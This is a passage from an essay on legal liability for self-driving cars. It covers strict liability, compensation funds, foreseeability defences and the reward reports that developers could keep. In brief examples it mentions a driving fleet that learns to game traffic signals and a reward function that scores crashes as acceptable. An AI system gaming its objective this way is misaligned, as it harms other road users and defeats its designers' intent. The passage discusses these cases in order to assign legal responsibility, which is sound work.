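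Huberman leaves open whether the user or the manufacturer should be the "employer". For a robotaxi they may be the same company, but for a private car the choice determines whether a family or a manufacturer pays. He also recognises that the employee is a legal fiction. Kim's warning about human-like language applies here, because a court that focuses on what the car did wrong may never examine the people who chose its data and reward.

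### Paying from a fund

A fund can compensate people without anyone winning a lawsuit. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a financial firm fails. The AI industry would at least partly fund them. The schemes would pay when a lawsuit has little chance because the harm was unforeseeable, or when suing would be too expensive or complicated. Ordinary liability would still apply in other cases. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer this to a wide use of strict liability, which they think would punish innovation and evade the problem of foreseeability.

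But if the fund pays only for unforeseeable harm, somebody has to decide which harms qualify. A developer facing a large claim would gain by calling the crash unforeseeable, since its competitors would then share the cost. The fund could prevent this by paying the injured person first and suing the developer afterwards if it suspected carelessness.

Huberman describes a broader scheme, proposed by Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, that avoids the foreseeability problem. Manufacturers of self-driving cars would pay into an insurance system that compensates victims without proof of negligence or a defect, and victims would lose the right to sue in tort. Setting the contributions would require predicting only how often crashes will happen and how much they will cost.

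The new EU law allows countries to compensate injured people who can't recover damages because a defence succeeds or the manufacturer is insolvent. A country may use an existing scheme or create one, preferably without using public money. A country that keeps the state-of-knowledge defence could therefore still protect the people who lose because of it.

### What it costs to drop the question

*An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) quotes four arguments for strict liability from the law professor David Vladeck. He argues that it compensates people who did nothing wrong, lets manufacturers spread the cost through their prices, spares both sides expensive litigation about fault, and may encourage innovation by making the rules predictable. The argument about litigation is particularly strong for learned policies, since an expert may have to retrain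 a network many times to show what went wrong.

Developers may object that they would pay for crashes no careful company could have prevented, even if their cars reduce injuries overall. Whether this discourages safer cars depends on what human drivers pay. Suppose the average injury crash costs $100,000 in compensation, and human drivers are liable for half of the crashes they are in. In Waymo's comparison, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so human drivers would pay about 19 cents a mile. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so a self-driving fleet with that rate would pay about 7 cents a mile if it were liable for every injury crash it was in.

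A fleet that was only 40 per cent safer than human drivers would prevent 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, but it would pay about 23 cents a mile, more than the drivers it replaced. Strict liability can therefore hold back a moderately safer car if human drivers pay only when at fault. German law largely avoids this imbalance at the first stage, because keepers are strictly liable for human-driven cars too.

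A developer that must pay for every injury also has a reason to look for hazards that no court would have blamed it for missing. Insurance weakens this incentive unless the premium depends on the developer's own safety record. If every company pays the same amount per mile into a fund, a company that spends heavily on testing saves its careless competitors money.

These regimes also produce fewer judgments about who was careless. A British insurer could pay a pedestrian within weeks without anyone establishing why the car failed to brake, and the insurer and manufacturer could then settle in private. Another developer whose cars had the same weakness would learn nothing from the crash. Smart and colleagues support strict liability in some contexts, but they also offer courts a more workable idea of fault, in which a developer is to blame if it skips a necessary test or fails to explain the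 system's limits. Crash investigators could apply that idea after the victim has been paid, if the developer had to give them its test records.

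## Should unpredictability excuse developers or count against them?

An American court hearing a negligence claim has to decide whether the developer was careless, although an insurer or a fund can pay an injured person without anyone deciding this. The developer may argue that nobody could have predicted what its driving policy did. Some legal writers think this argument should count in the developer's favour. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Cecil Abungu, a doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that it shouldn't, because developers choose to build systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

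### The case for an excuse

If a healthy driver faints for the first time in her life and hits a cyclist, most people wouldn't blame her, because she couldn't have known to stay at home, however careful she was. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that an act is excusable if the person did not foresee harm and could not have done so with due care. A developer seems to deserve the same treatment if it tested its policy as well as anyone knows how and the policy then failed in a way that no test could reveal. Yavar Bathaee, one of the writers Abungu answers, asks how a court can expect a reasonable person to foresee what the system's builders could not. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating add that making people pay for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make them more careful, because they can't guard against a danger they don't know about.

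The developer of a self-driving car is like a driver who knows she has seizures but doesn't know when the next one will come. A jury deciding whether she was careless would ask how often she has them, whether she took her medicine and whether she should have been driving at all. It wouldn't matter that she could not have predicted the moment of the seizure. A developer also knows that its driving policy will sometimes fail, and it can estimate how often. It has a good defence if it took reasonable care with that risk, but the unpredictability of a particular failure is not a defence in itself.

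Under strict liability, people must pay for some kinds of harm even if they were careful, so having to pay doesn't imply that they were at fault. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's blasting and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The unfairness of holding a developer responsible for harm it couldn't predict is therefore a better argument against blaming the developer than against making it compensate the victim.

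Developers can also argue that hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, makes a crash seem easier to foresee than it was. Suppose a street scene has twelve features that matter, such as the angle of the sun and the speed of a pedestrian, and each has ten possible settings. That makes a trillion scenes, and a simulator running a thousand per second would need about 32 years to test them all. After a crash, an expert can load the one scene that went wrong and show the jury in a minute that the car fails in it.

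Sympathy can distort the judgement too. In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Rane cites experiments in which people rated an outcome as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child, and evidence that people blame self-driving cars for mistakes more than they blame human drivers. None of this changes what the developer could have known. American courts tell juries to consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but jurors can't forget the outcome. The bias matters most when they have to judge whether a particular situation was foreseeable, and less when the evidence is a crash rate that the developer calculated before releasing the policy.

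The third argument for an excuse is that wide liability could delay cars that save lives. A robotaxi company has to pay for the injuries its cars cause, but nobody pays it for the crashes they avoid. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls this kind of problem "benefit externalization" and counts it among the few ways AI actually strains tort law. Waymo's cars are in 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If fear of lawsuits kept a fleet with that record from driving 4 million miles a week for a year, human drivers covering the same distance would have about 645 more injury crashes than the fleet would have had.

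That calculation assumes the fleet is as safe as Waymo's, which a developer can't know for certain before release. If the policy were worse than human drivers, the same delay would prevent injuries. Weil explains the opposite problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*: a company that doesn't pay for the harm it causes will put too many risky products on the market. Waymo drove its 271 million miles under ordinary American liability law, so the present rules have not stopped at least one careful developer.

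### Opacity as a choice

Abungu's reply starts from abstraction, the practice of defining a problem while leaving out some of its details. An engineer designing a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. The developer of a learned system specifies the inputs, the outputs and a score to maximise, and lets training determine everything in between. The developer could have used a simpler model that people can read, but chose a large network because it performs better. It could also have written more of the behaviour by hand instead of choosing a reward function and letting the system explore. Abungu argues that the developer made these choices for its own benefit and shouldn't be able to use the resulting confusion as a defence.

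Abungu rejects the defense that everyone in the industry builds systems this way, arguing that courts have long been willing to find a whole industry's custom careless. Abungu also gives companies little credit for spending heavily on research to interpret their networks, since they mostly do so after putting performance first.

The argument depends on how good the alternative is, and Abungu accepts that more readable models are usually less accurate. The research behind that statement concerns machine learning in general, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true for self-driving cars. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Given a list of nearby objects, a tree could choose a speed and an engineer could follow its reasoning. It would have much more trouble producing that list from a camera image of two million pixels, because no single pixel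 indicates whether a cyclist is there. A tree with enough questions to do so would be too big for anyone to read. Rane points out that earlier AI researchers tried to write down all the knowledge a machine would need and failed because they kept encountering things they had left out.

Developers can realistically choose between a single end-to-end network and a design with learned components whose detections and predictions people can inspect. Waymo uses the second design and has a strong safety record, so a car can be partly inspectable and still drive well. No one yet knows whether a purely end-to-end car would drive better or worse.

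However, a car isn't necessarily predictable just because people can read how its software reaches decisions. Investigators could follow the labels and predicted paths from Uber's software in Tempe second by second, and engineers had written several of the rules that interacted badly. The readable output helped people explain the crash but not prevent it. A car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would also encounter situations its developers hadn't anticipated. Some of the unpredictability therefore comes from developers' choices, and the rest from situations on the road.

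Choosing the opaque design may even be the careful thing to do. Suppose cars using a readable policy would be in 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and cars using an opaque one in 0.67. Over 200 million miles, there would be 300 crashes with the readable policy and 134 with the opaque one. A court should not penalise a developer for preferring the opaque policy, but it can still make the developer bear the consequences of the missing explanation. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that the lack of a lifeguard was not the cause, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A court could similarly shift the burden of proof to a developer that kept no usable record of its car's decisions.

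### Where should courts relax the test?

Abungu proposes changing how judges decide whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care. The proposal covers only personal injuries caused by AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. Abungu's examples are a hospital scheduler and a program that turns on a stove, but a robotaxi seems to fit the description. The change would depend on how a state's courts handle duty now.

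| How judges decide on duty | Examples | What Abungu would change |
|---|---|---|
| They presume that the harm was foreseeable | Oregon | Nothing |
| They presume a duty but can reject it for reasons of public policy | Iowa, Nebraska | Judges could reject it only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security |
| They examine the particular facts | New York | Judges would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |

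Misalignment here means that the system pursues something its developer did not intend. Juries would still decide on the facts whether the developer took reasonable care and whether any carelessness was a proximate cause of the injury. Abungu wants to stop judges from dismissing claims before a jury hears them. Kentucky's courts moved away from fact-specific decisions about duty largely because judges were dismissing too many cases.

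This would help in a case like the robotaxi that stalls across a junction and delays an ambulance. Under current law, a New York judge might decide that the developer could not have foreseen danger to a patient somewhere else. Under Abungu's rule, the stall is a malfunction, the patient's death is a personal injury, and the family's claim goes ahead. The rule would make much less difference to a pedestrian whom the car hits, because duty is seldom in dispute in such cases. The developer is more likely to contest proximate cause by telling the jury that the chain of events was too strange, and Abungu's rule would still allow that argument.

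Under Weil's proposal, as Abungu describes it, courts should hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. A developer whose network relied on crosswalk paint could then no longer escape liability by pointing to that strange mechanism, because every developer anticipates the risk of hitting pedestrians. The approach needs some limit, or every injury would count as foreseeable. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, warns that writers on AI liability have largely sidestepped causation, even though it helps keep tort law fair and efficient.

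Even if proximate cause is widened, the injured person must still prove carelessness. Weil considers this extremely difficult because the injured person must identify a reasonable precaution, other than not releasing the system, that would have prevented the injury. This is a serious obstacle for someone suing over a general-purpose AI model, but a less serious one for someone hit by a self-driving car, who can point to an independent emergency brake or a narrower operational design domain.

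Weil mainly proposes strict liability for AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. Courts could apply the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. Driving is common, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would be hard to call abnormally dangerous. The rule would better fit a developer that released a barely tested driving policy in a crowded city.

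Herbosch wants smaller legal changes. He rejects the view that unpredictable behaviour breaks the causal link between a developer and an injury. According to Abungu, he thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer could have foreseen the category of harm. He compares uncertainty about what an AI system caused with medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. Courts already handle those cases, and they can likewise hear evidence about whether a better driving policy would have stopped the car in time.

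Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Judge Bloom rejected a similar theory in *Benavides*, but Herbosch's version could work if the developer had set a written standard for its data. If a company required 10,000 clips of people crossing the street outside crosswalks but trained on 2,000, the driving policy would depart from the intended design, which the plaintiffs in *Benavides* could not show. But a company that had set no standard would avoid liability under this theory, which gives companies a reason not to write one.

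Courts could also make carelessness easier to prove. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that they extend a malfunction doctrine from product liability to negligence. In product liability, the doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if nobody can find the faulty part. Ramakrishnan writes about foundation models, but the idea would suit a case where a self-driving car hits a parked fire engine in clear daylight. It would be less useful when a careful human driver might have crashed too.

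### The developer that doesn't look

Rane focuses more on who has the knowledge than on legal stages. Ordinary people are bad at predicting how AI will fail, because it often fails in ways that people don't. In one experiment, an image classifier seemed to recognise wolves very well, but it was recognising the snow in the background of most wolf photographs. Someone who saw only its correct answers would have had no reason to suspect this. Rane's paradox is that the developer, which has the system, the data and the computing power to find such faults, also has the least incentive to look for them.

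Suppose a set of tests costs $1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a fault. The fault would cost $10 million to repair and would otherwise cause injuries worth $20 million. Testing, and repairing the fault if it is there, costs $4 million on average and prevents $6 million of harm, so the tests are worth running. But a developer that doesn't test pays for the injuries only if a court decides that it should have found the fault. If q is the chance of that decision, the developer's expected bill is:

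0.3 × q × $20 million = q × $6 million

Testing saves the developer money only if q, the chance that it is held liable for a harm it didn't test for, is more than two-thirds. Under strict liability q is 1, so testing saves money. The figures are invented and leave out other reasons to test, such as avoiding recalls and bad publicity, but they show how developers can have less reason to look for harms when courts more readily accept that nobody could have foreseen them.

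Rane would put the burden of proof on the developer. Courts would presume that AI behaves differently from people and less predictably, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. Regulators would presume that the public will wrongly credit AI with a human understanding of the world. To rebut these presumptions, a developer would have to publish a thorough analysis of its system's behaviour and let independent testers check its data and code and try the system on a representative sample of real uses. It would also have to accept a new review before using the system for a different purpose.

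Rane applies this to a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. The company could not blame her for failing to expect the car's mistake unless it could show that it had warned her enough, perhaps with a visible label on the car. It would start the case at a disadvantage if it had kept its pedestrian tests secret. Officials could have used published results to keep the car away from busy streets until it improved.

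Taken literally, the presumption against dangerous uses would keep every self-driving car off the road by default. Waymo could try to rebut it with its crash record, but a new company would have only simulations and tests with safety drivers. Rane also suggests that a company which publishes its test results might become less responsible for later crashes, because the harm is then more foreseeable to others. That makes sense for a city that lets the cars in after reading the results, but little sense for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Under ordinary negligence law, publishing a fault would normally make the company more responsible, because it proves the company knew about it.

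Rane's account of the Tempe crash also makes it sound more mysterious than it was. Rane writes that the precise cause remains unclear and speculates that the car had not learned about jaywalkers, or had seen too few of a particular kind, such as red-haired ones. Federal investigators had found more, including the rule Uber designed that assigned a crossing goal only to pedestrians near crosswalks. Some of the mystery is real, because a trained network may have produced the software's changing labels for Herzberg.

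The difference matters to Rane's own aim of holding developers responsible, because a court that assumed the car had taught itself to ignore jaywalkers might never ask who designed the rule about crosswalks. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so no court had to consider either explanation.

### Writing down what the car was trained to do

A developer's choices are easier to judge if it recorded them at the time. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and what evidence would show that choice was wrong. The developer updates the document whenever the system or its surroundings change. It also covers the options the designers rejected and what happened after release, whereas a model card, an older kind of document, describes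 a finished model. The proposal suits self-driving cars because the company keeps replacing the driving policy, even though each version is frozen.

The simple reward function from earlier sections might produce entries like these, which are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | One point per metre, minus 100,000 for a collision |
| Rejected alternative | A collision penalty of 829 million, because the car never moved in training |
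| Known weakness | Driving scores better than parking even with a collision every 101 kilometres |
| Evaluation | A separate test of traffic law, not used in training |
| Reason to update | The fleet enters a new city, or a car finds a way around a stop line |
| Change log | In March, engineers added a penalty for entering the oncoming lane at red lights |

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert and colleagues explain how such records could affect liability. A report that set out the risks of each design beforehand would make more harms foreseeable and would let a court treat a bad design decision as negligent. It could also help divide responsibility. In their example, a fleet learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area and disrupts everyone else's journeys. The designers may be at fault if they failed to record the behaviour. If they did record it, the fault may lie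 with city planners who let the fleet in anyway, or with managers who hid the report from the planners.

The same record could count against a developer that tests thoroughly. Suppose its tests reveal a rare fault that would cost $25 million to repair and is expected to cause $20 million of injuries. Under the Hand formula, the developer may reasonably leave the fault unrepaired. But a jury would see a document showing that the company priced people's injuries and chose to accept them, and it might award punitive damages. A competitor that never ran the tests would have no such document. Knox and colleagues' advice to express the whole reward in dollars would make the document clearer and even harder to defend. To reduce the legal risk, a cautious company lawyer might tell the engineers to write less down.

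Lawmakers could keep such records out of court, much as Rule 407 generally does with repairs made after an injury, so that developers have less to fear from testing. But an injured person would then lose the best evidence against a company that knew about a fault and could have fixed it cheaply. Rane suggests legally protecting companies that volunteer safety information, but only in low-risk or extraordinary cases, and city driving is not low-risk.

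A better rule would probably require the records from every developer and presume fault when they are missing. A company would then gain nothing by refusing to look for risks. The EU's new product liability law already works similarly when a company withholds evidence. A complete, dated record would also protect a careful developer from hindsight bias, because the jury would see the thousands of other risks the engineers were weighing at the time. The rules would have to make each company record how likely and how severe each risk seemed, and what it did about it, so that it couldn't bury one serious fault among 5,000 trivial ones.
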